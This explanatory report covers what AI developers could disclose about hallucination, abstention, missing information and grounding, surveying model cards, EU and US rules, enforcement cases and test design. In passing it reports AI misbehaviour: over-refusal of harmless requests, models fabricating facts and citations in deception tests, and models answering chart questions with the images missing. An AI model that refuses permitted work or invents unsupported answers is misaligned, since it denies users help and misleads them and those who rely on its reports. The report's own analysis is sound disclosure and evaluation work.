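# Model reliability notes: what AI developers should disclose about abstention, missing facts and grounding

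## What a model reliability note is, and the terms it uses

A model reliability note is a short public statement, in plain language, of how and how often a deployed AI model fails on facts. The note should cover how often the model gives wrong answers, when it declines to answer, what it does when information is missing, and whether its answers match the source documents. Developers already publish some of this in the reports released with new models, but they use different headings and measures, so comparing two products takes considerable work.

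Suppose a tenant uploads her lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give to leave early, and which page the rule is on. Page 9 of the lease has a break clause, a provision that lets a tenant end the lease before its term ends. The clause requires three months' notice.

The model might ignore the file and answer from memory that the law lets any tenant leave on thirty days' notice, when there is no such law where she lives.

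Or perhaps she scanned only the first eight pages. The model still replies that the clause on page 9 requires two months. Two months is an ordinary figure for a lease, so it is hard to notice that the model made it up.

Even when the model has the complete lease, it can correctly answer three months but wrongly cite page 6, which is about repairs.

### Hallucination and grounding

All of these are hallucinations under the usual broad definition, which covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. But "false" and "unsupported" are different faults. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from Huang and colleagues between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the context or instructions that the user supplied. The invented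 thirty-day law is a factuality error. The citation of page 6 is a faithfulness error, even though three months is the right answer.

A developer who checks only whether answers are true would mark the page 6 reply correct, but one who checks citations would mark it wrong. A "hallucination rate" therefore means very little until the developer names the measure. Even for the same marked answers, the rate depends on whether the developer divides the errors by all the questions or only by those the model tried to answer.

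Developers often look for factuality errors with a closed-book test, in which the model answers from memory, without search or documents. A grader, such as a person or another model, then marks each answer. Graders can make mistakes. Terven and colleagues point out that software which matches answers against a list of accepted wordings can reject a valid answer that is worded differently, so a "wrong" mark does not by itself show that the model hallucinated.

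An answer is grounded when the documents that the user supplied, or that the system retrieved or cited, support every claim in it. Grounding is assessed claim by claim, so a reply with one supported sentence and one unsupported sentence is only partly grounded. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the tenant had uploaded an old draft of her lease with a one-month break clause, the answer "one month", with a citation to the right page of the draft, would have been fully grounded but wrong about her tenancy.

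### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, for lack of knowledge or information. For example, when page 9 is missing from a file, the model should say so and ask for it.

The remedy depends on whether the model lacks reliable information or the request lacks a fact. If the tenant asks about an obscure local housing rule on which the model has no reliable information, she has to look elsewhere. If the request lacks a fact, such as the ninth page, the country she lives in or the date she signed, she can supply it, provided the model's answer identifies what is missing. "Missing facts" refers to this second situation. The model can still give a partial answer, limited to what the first eight pages contain about ending the lease.

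A related problem is the false premise, an untrue assumption built into a question. If the tenant asked which clause lets her leave after six months, and no clause does, "I don't know" would be a poor reply because she needs to hear that there is no such clause. Terven and colleagues mention AbstentionBench, a test collection that covers both missing information and false premises. The questions in their own experiments all have reference answers, so a model has reason to abstain only when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A developer's results on questions like these therefore don't show how a model would handle the eight-page lease.

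Frequent abstention is not a merit in itself. Terven and colleagues observe that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless. Their word "refuses" is natural here, but it can cause confusion that a note has to avoid.

In safety work, a refusal means that the model, or a filter around it, declines a task because the developer does not want it done, regardless of whether the model has the information to do it. For example, the system should refuse to help a tenant forge her landlord's signature. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, reports that in some contexts ChatGPT refuses to write image prompts on sensitive subjects. Over-refusal is the error of turning away a harmless request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers it under safeguards.

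"I can't help with that" may mean that the model lacks the information or that a filter blocked the answer. If graders count both as abstention, a model with strict filters will look more careful about facts than it is. Graders need to count the two separately, and to tell them apart they need to see the question as well as the reply.

### Model cards and system cards

The model card, a structured summary of a model's intended use, test results and limits, is the oldest of the documents from which a reliability note can borrow. Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* recounts that researchers first wrote templates for describing datasets, then added questions about the models that developers trained on them. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019.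 They had in mind cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Buyers of such systems had almost no documentation that could have warned them, whereas makers of electronic components had long supplied datasheets on how each part performs under test.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a record of one or two pages, under nine headings.

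| Heading | What the developer states there |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended Use | Planned uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | The measures, the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, uncertainty |
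| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them |
| Training Data | The same for the training data, or a minimum where details are confidential |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, groups absent from the tests, advice on use |

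Much of this carries over to a reliability note, especially the out-of-scope uses, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. But none of the prompts under the nine headings covers abstention or grounding, probably because of the kind of model Mitchell and colleagues were describing. Their two worked examples are a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. These return a label and a score, and have no sources to cite.

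The system card came from a different complaint. A product often combines several models with other software, and Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that a card for one model leaves out what the combination does. Meta's example was an image classifier, which can help to flag harmful content in one system and to recommend posts in another, with quite different consequences for the people concerned. In February 2022 the company published a prototype system card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for system cards that cover security and governance, credits Meta with formalising the idea. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta announced 22 more system cards in June 2023 and said that users without expertise should be able to understand them.

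Developers of large language models soon gave the term "system card" another meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card as an appendix, which described the model's dangers and how the company had addressed them through training, monitoring and usage policies. Factual reliability was prominent in it, and the first limitation listed in its abstract is "producing convincing text that is subtly false". Today a system card is a long report, published with a model's release, on tests of the model and the safeguards around it. But usage varies. Google still uses the older name, "model card", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of an Anthropic system card, calls the document a "200+ page model card".

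Neither kind of document is yet a reliability note, and length is the most obvious reason. Workroom Productions, which writes for software testers, counted six pages of assessment and benchmarks for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the card for Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages and acknowledges that parts of it went unread. Most readers of such cards are specialists, and the order of the material follows their concerns. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons first, then the automation of AI research, then cyberattacks. A developer has good reason to put such serious matters first. The cards also contain material on honesty, but the tenant with the lease would have to know it was there, find it, and work out which measures applied to her question.

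Short cards do exist, but they have a different gap, as they focus more on helping people use a model than on its limits and risks. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Their median length was about 1,040 words, close to the one or two pages of the original plan. These cards mostly help practitioners try the model, trace it to related code or cite it. Twelve of the 18 had explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a wider sample of 100 cards from the same site, where over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses.

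### The model and the product around it

Now suppose the tenant did scan page 9, but the chatbot's file reader dropped it because the scan was faint. The language model has the same eight pages as before and the tenant gets the same invented clause, but the fault began in the file reader, which is separate software.

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The deployed product is everything the user deals with: the model, the developer's standing instructions, the file reader, a search tool if there is one, the safety filters and the screen that shows the answer. Each of these can change how often the user gets a wrong answer. For example, search may make up for a model's poor recall of facts, and a file reader that loses pages can cause a good model to give wrong answers.

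Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November 2026, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two are "the same underlying model". Both configurations have therefore learned the same things, but their rates of safety refusals may differ, so a developer who tested Mythos and reported the result as Fable's would mislead users who ask about biology.

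Developers often have sound reasons to test a model without its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools) without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Readers need this information for any figure. A reliability note describes the deployed product, so it should label any result for the model without its safeguards.

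Products also change after release. Meta warned in 2022 that no system card is definitive, because the systems keep changing and the company runs experiments that show different users different versions. It suggested adding time stamps. Mitchell and colleagues had made a similar point with their toxicity card, which compares versions 1 and 5 of one classifier to show how much a model can change between releases. If a reliability note lacks a version and a date, readers may not notice that it has become outdated.

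### Who reads a note, and what they decide

The individual user's decision, whether to rely on an answer or check it, is the smallest and most frequent. For the tenant, checking means opening page 6 before she writes to her landlord. She doesn't need a precise error rate, but she does need to know that the product sometimes cites the wrong page and may fail to detect that a page is missing.

A buyer, such as a housing charity that wants a tool for its advisers, has to decide which product to choose, which tasks to give it, and how many hours of human checking to pay for. For these decisions, it needs figures that it can compare across products.

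A company that builds on the model will change what the note describes by adding its own instructions, its own documents and perhaps its own file reader. It has to decide which model to start from and what to put around it, such as a check that counts pages before the model sees them. It also has to judge how much of the developer's testing still applies to the new product, so it needs more detail about the test settings than a user would want. *Blueprints of Trust* argues more broadly that companies which integrate models need more than a model card to manage the risks of the whole system.

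A regulator decides whether evidence supports a developer's public claims and whether to ask for more evidence. Sometimes it also enforces legal duties of disclosure.

Some of these readers have more influence than others on the people who write the documents. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a review of the model card framework, reports a concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. Some of those people never use the product, such as the landlord who receives a confident letter about a thirty-day law. Mitchell and colleagues did include people like him in their list of readers, as "impacted individuals" who might use a card to pursue remedies.

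"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, a weakness that reliability notes share. The paper says cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and it recommends outside audits alongside them. Buyers and regulators have the most reason to ask for an audit, since they have to compare what different developers claim about themselves.

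## What law and industry norms already ask developers to disclose

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws on advanced models in California and New York require a developer to tell the public how often its chatbot gives wrong answers. The AI Act requires developers to state accuracy only for certain high-risk uses, and this information goes to the organisations that use the system. The two state laws deal with catastrophes. If a company chooses to advertise an error rate, consumer protection law requires it to have evidence for that rate.

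### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

In the AI Act, a model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a "general-purpose AI model", and its developer is the "provider". According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the rules cover a model if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above 10²⁵, the Act treats the model as posing "systemic risk", which brings further duties. Many well-known language models are in this upper group. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

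Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, what a provider must disclose depends on who receives it. National authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request technical documentation. Companies that build the model into their products, called "downstream providers", must receive enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The tenant with the lease can therefore find out roughly what kind of text the model learned from, but Article 53 gives her no right to know how often it misreads a contract. Providers of free and open-source models must still publish the training summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

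The Act's annexes list the minimum contents of each document and mostly leave out factual reliability. Article 53 mentions evaluation results as part of the technical documentation, but Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a law firm's reproduction of the relevant annex, lists them only among the extra items for models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must also describe their evaluation criteria, their metrics and their method for identifying limitations. Providers give all of this to officials who ask for it. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers the information for downstream providers, includes intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, input and output formats, licence and training data, but has no item for accuracy.

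A company that builds a lease-reading tool could still argue that the provider owes it more information. Article 53 requires the documentation to contain the listed items and also to give a good understanding of the model's limitations, so sending only those items might not be enough. The Commission can amend both annexes as the technology develops, and could add error rates that way. It can also set common methods of measurement, but the article mentions computing resources and energy use in particular.

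### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. When the Commission released it in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, according to CSET, while Meta announced that it would not sign. Article 53 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised European standards, although CSET describes the Code's signatories as having it too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

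The chapter includes a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, with columns showing whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. It has no column for the public, and signatories do not have to publish any of the completed Form. They must publish contact details that officials and downstream providers can use to request information, and the chapter encourages them to consider publishing the information in the Form as well.

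The Form has no field for accuracy, evaluation results or error rates, although it is detailed in other areas. Providers report the energy used in training to at least two significant figures, and the recommended length for the description of the training process is 400 words. The closest entries to reliability cover intended uses and the kinds of product a company can integrate the model into. A provider could write there that nobody should rely on the model for unsupervised legal advice, but it could also leave this out, because the Form accepts a description of either intended or restricted uses.

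Downstream providers can request additional information that they need for a good understanding of the model's limitations. A signatory must supply it within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, subject to protection for trade secrets. The company with the lease tool could ask, for example, how often the model invents the contents of a page missing from a file. The tenant could not make the same request under the Code.

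### Hallucination as a systemic risk

An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, lists possible sources of that risk. They include a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources of information and, as a separate item, "lack of performance reliability".

According to CSET, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They then use this list to look for other systemic risks, examining tendencies such as hallucination. They consider whether each tendency could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health. A provider could complete this assessment conscientiously without measuring how often its model gives tenants the wrong notice period.

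Signatories describe their evaluations and results in detail to the AI Office on request. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

The chapter's glossary is more useful for writing a reliability note than its rules on publication. The glossary's examples of rigorous evaluation include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reporting how closely human graders agree. Developers should also document how the test environment differs from real use. The Code applies these standards to systemic risks, but they suit tests of factual answers equally well.

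### Declared accuracy for high-risk systems

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a reliability note in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 15 of the Act requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use, which go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

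The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must give the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. Suppose a housing authority buys a system that reads applicants' documents to assess eligibility for a rent subsidy. An incomplete upload is foreseeable, so there is a good case that the provider should explain what the system does with one. But neither article expressly mentions missing information, and a provider might interpret the duty more narrowly.

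Neither article prescribes a metric. Suppose the system declines 40 of 100 test questions, answers 48 correctly and gets 12 wrong. The provider could declare an accuracy of 48%, counting every question, or 80%, counting only those the system answered. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*) urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. The authority should ask for the number of declined questions as well as the accuracy percentage.

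These duties are not yet in force, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and public benefits. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even when the duties take effect, a general chatbot that helps a tenant read her lease will probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

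### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws on advanced AI require developers to publish more than the EU's Code does, but the required information is different. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For each new model they release, these developers must publish a report on their website that gives the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

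Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading hallucination rate would normally fall under consumer law instead.

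New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer could comply with both laws without publishing any figures on wrong answers, abstention or grounding.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could in principle check a company's published error rates, but the reported terms do not require companies to publish any.

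### Voluntary promises about limitations

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, societal risks, the results of adversarial testing and "significant limitations in performance" that affect where people should use the model. If people use a product to read contracts, a tendency to invent the contents of missing pages would surely count as such a limitation. But the companies did not agree on which limitations to measure or how, so a general warning that the model can make mistakes might satisfy the promise.

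The commitments were also vague about timing, as a dispute in 2025 showed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. In April, TechCrunch and Fortune reported that the card was missing, and critics accused Google of breaking its promises on transparency. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short card, which several governance specialists considered too thin.

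Google's distinction makes some sense, since a developer may still be changing an experimental model and its test results may soon be out of date. But people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro for real work, so a short, dated note with provisional figures would have served them better than a full card several weeks later.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, tracks how much developers disclose. It gives each company a point for every indicator its disclosures satisfy, out of 100 indicators that cover how the model is made, the model itself and its use after release. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's researchers, was also vice-chair of the working group behind the EU's transparency chapter.

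In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed both the indicators and the group of companies between editions, so the fall does not mean that the same companies disclosed that much less.

The Index has covered limitations since its first edition in 2023, which had indicators for whether a developer describes its model's limitations, demonstrates them and has a third party evaluate them. These indicators measure disclosure rather than reliability, so a developer could earn the points by reporting that its model constantly invents facts. A buyer can use the Index to judge how open a company is in general, but needs other evidence on how often its product is wrong.

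### When a company advertises its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. By the time it settled with the Texas Attorney General in September 2024, it had announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Healthcare Dive reported that the company said its "critical hallucination rate" was below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" was below one in 100,000.

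These are the same number, because 0.001% is one in 100,000. To tell the two claims apart, a hospital would need to know what Pieces meant by "critical" and "severe". It would also need to know the unit, because 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations if the rate was per summary, but could contain many more if it was per sentence.

Such a low rate is also hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need a random sample of about 300,000 items to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

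The Office of the Texas Attorney General concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. In its press release, the office also stated more firmly that the investigation found Pieces had made deceptive claims. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes the more cautious allegation that the company's statements "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

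Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reported that the company also noted it had made no financial settlement. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was accurate.

The agreement is nevertheless the most specific precedent for a reliability note. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. State AG Report, which covers the work of state attorneys general, adds that the company must disclose any known risk of error. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate the claim instead of making the disclosures about metrics. The terms run for five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end them after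 one. They bind only Pieces, but any developer can follow them by printing a metric's definition and calculation beside the figure.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general rule on advertising. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as test results, the company must have at least that much proof.

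The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model was suited to academic writing. The resulting order prohibits Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. A chatbot developer would run a similar risk if it measured hallucinations on encyclopedia questions and advertised the result to people who want help with their leases.

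### Coverage of abstention, missing facts and grounding

In the table, "indirect" means that a general duty could cover the property although the text does not name it.

| Instrument | Who receives the information | Abstention | Missing facts | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Officials on request; downstream providers; the public for the training summary only | Indirect, through "limitations" | Indirect, through "limitations" | Indirect, through "limitations" |
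| Model Documentation Form | Officials on request; downstream providers | No field | No field | No field |
| Code of Practice, safety and security | AI Office; the public for some summaries | Not named | Not named | Partly named, as a tendency to "hallucinate" or obscure sources, where this could create systemic risk |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (from December 2027) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Indirect, if the accuracy metric counts declined questions | Indirect, through foreseeable circumstances and input specifications | Indirect, if the accuracy metric includes it |
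| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The public, with some reports to the state | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Terms reported so far concern controls and audits | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The public | Indirect, through "significant limitations" | Indirect, through "significant limitations" | Indirect, through "significant limitations" |
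| Pieces settlement | Readers of the company's advertising | Only if Pieces advertises a metric for it | Only if Pieces advertises a metric for it | Definition and calculation of any advertised hallucination rate |
| FTC rule on advertising | No routine disclosure; the company must hold evidence | Only if the company makes a claim | Only if the company makes a claim | Only if the company makes a claim |

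## Choosing the system, the questions and the sample to test

An error rate depends on how the developer set up the product, which questions it asked and who marked the answers. The developer has to settle these before the test begins and state them beside the result.

### Conditions that change the result

Turning off web search can nearly double a model's error rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors with search and 88.0% without it, which means the share of answers with errors rose from 6.1% to 12.0%.

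Search also affects the comparison with the previous model. OpenAI advertised that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. That is true with search on, but without search the reduction was under 6%, according to the company's table.

Press accounts of the system card give slightly lower rates. Lyubimova reports 5.8%, evidently with browsing on, and the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites the news site Mashable for a figure of 10.9% without browsing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measures both the share of responses with at least one major factual error and the share of individual claims with an error. The 5.8% is a share of responses, while Lyubimova gives 0.8% for claims, so a developer could truthfully advertise either figure for the same set of answers.

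A note should state at least these conditions:

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, and the date of the test |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether users get it by default |
| Search and files | Whether search was on, and which file reader handled uploads |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, or a fair description of them |
| Language | The language of the questions and answers |
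| Fallback | Whether a second model could answer, and how often it did |

The exact name matters because OpenAI used "GPT-5" for a family that included gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and several smaller models. Even the exact name may not be enough. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking with browsing made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. Lyubimova's figures from the December card are 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model name. A change in the model alone would hardly explain why one rate fell by three quarters while the other rose by half. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims, so the two sets of figures are not good evidence of a trend.

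Reasoning effort is the amount of computation the model may use before it answers. OpenAI ran its December tests at the maximum available, which was "xhigh" for GPT-5.2 and only "high" for GPT-5.1. It also ran them in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, so a tenant on the default setting may see a different error rate from the published one.

Instructions can have a larger effect. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed this test 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict requirements for the output, such as a bare whole number, and 54% when the requirements were looser. A company that instructs its lease tool to reply with only a number of months should test the tool with that instruction.

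OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on professional translations of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The model got 8.7% of the questions wrong in Spanish and 19.2% in Yoruba, so an English result is a poor guide for a tenant who writes in Yoruba.

The file reader needs testing too. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on 100 tasks that another company, Surge AI, devised using long PDF documents. Artificial Analysis first extracts the text with a program called LiteParse, so that every model receives the same words. Surge AI instead sends the raw file to each developer's document feature. The two companies also use different graders, and Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable. Its approach is sensible for comparing models, but the developer of a lease chatbot should test with the product's own file reader and include some faint scans.

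Some products pass some requests to a second model. When Anthropic's safety filters flagged a message to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this fallback in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported it in under 5% of user sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who used Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. They had to choose between a "pure" test of Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks.

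A reliability note describes the product, so it needs the practical version. Its author can't assume that harmless questions will avoid a fallback to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also check files and search results, so content that the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

### Where the questions come from

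Only a random sample of real use can directly estimate how often users get a wrong answer. OpenAI's factuality tests come close, since they use prompts that the company describes as representative of ChatGPT conversations. Such prompts have no answer key, so the grader has to research each claim. A random sample can also miss rare subjects. If one question in a thousand is about break clauses, a sample of 500 will probably contain none.

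OpenAI partly addressed this by sorting its prompts by subject. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions. Since 5.8% of all responses had a major error, the rate for each field is probably a share of claims rather than of responses, but OpenAI does not specify this in the text of the system card.

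Conversations that users flagged as wrong are easier to collect. Developers can use them to test whether a new version fixes known failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But users report only the errors they notice, so these conversations don't show the error rate in general use. The tenant might flag a citation to a page about repairs, but she would probably never flag an invented notice period of two months.

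Testing on flagged conversations also exaggerates the new version's improvement. Suppose the old model gets a particular question wrong half the time. The question enters the set only after a failure, but the old model would have an even chance of getting it right if asked again. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore luck, so the developer should rerun the old model on the same prompts and compare the new model with that result.

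Deliberately hard questions help distinguish strong models because they produce enough errors to show differences clearly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, whose designers filtered the questions to keep them challenging for the leading models. But the error rate on such a test depends on how strict the filter was, and there is no reliable way to convert it into a rate for ordinary use.

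In OpenAI's tests for deception, which includes fabricated facts and citations, harder prompts raised the rate by different proportions for different models. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic and 5.4% of an adversarial set, more than three times the rate. For GPT-5.1 Thinking the figures were 7.7% and 11.8%, an increase of about half. In a separate test for bias, OpenAI divides the result by ten because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as usual. The deception figures suggest that a reliability note shouldn't use a fixed conversion like this.

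Exam-style benchmarks have fixed questions and known answers, so anyone can repeat them and compare developers, but they are weaker evidence about a product. Many are multiple-choice, which rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Public tests with open-ended answers can also be easier than real use. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of about 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on LongFact and FActScore, which check the claims in longer factual answers, compared with 4.5% of claims in ChatGPT traffic.

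Developers should therefore base the main figure in a note on a random sample of real questions and label any other results by type. A product that has not launched has no real questions yet, so its developer could ask housing advisers to write questions from their case files and call the result provisional.

### Leaked, easy and outdated questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers, which makes it look more reliable than it will be on a tenant's question.

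Artificial Analysis looks for this by publishing some questions and keeping others private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, compares scores on the two groups across 86 models. The scores had a correlation of r = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Both numbers are necessary because if every model gained ten points on the public questions, the correlation would still be high, but the average difference would show the gain.

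These results show little sign of leakage, but models had hardly had time to learn the new public questions, because Artificial Analysis had just removed the 600 it published with the first version. The comparison is more useful as a baseline, since it shows that the two groups were about equally hard at launch. If models later do much better on the public group, leakage will be the likely reason. A developer can do the same by printing a few test questions in its note and keeping the rest private.

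Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy to separate the models. The test shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores to the change in the dataset, not to any decline in the models.

A note that compares two versions of a product must use the same questions for both, because the choice of questions affects the scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 40. Without 30 easy questions that it answered correctly, it has 30 correct and 20 wrong out of 70, and its net score falls to 14. The share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 29%, although the model's answers have not changed.

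Answer keys can also be wrong. OpenAI used a revised test of long-document reading for GPT-5.2 because about 5% of the tasks in the earlier version had incorrect answers in the key. Correct answers to legal questions can also change when the law does. If a legislature lengthens the notice period for tenants in June, a system that gives the new period will be marked wrong under a key from May. The developer should date the key and recheck it before each test.

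### How many questions to ask

Suppose a developer draws 500 prompts at random and finds that the chatbot answers 50 of them wrongly. The observed rate is 10%, but another 500 prompts would give a somewhat different number. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of prompts. Here it gives 2.6 percentage points, so the note should report 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points. If the developer repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

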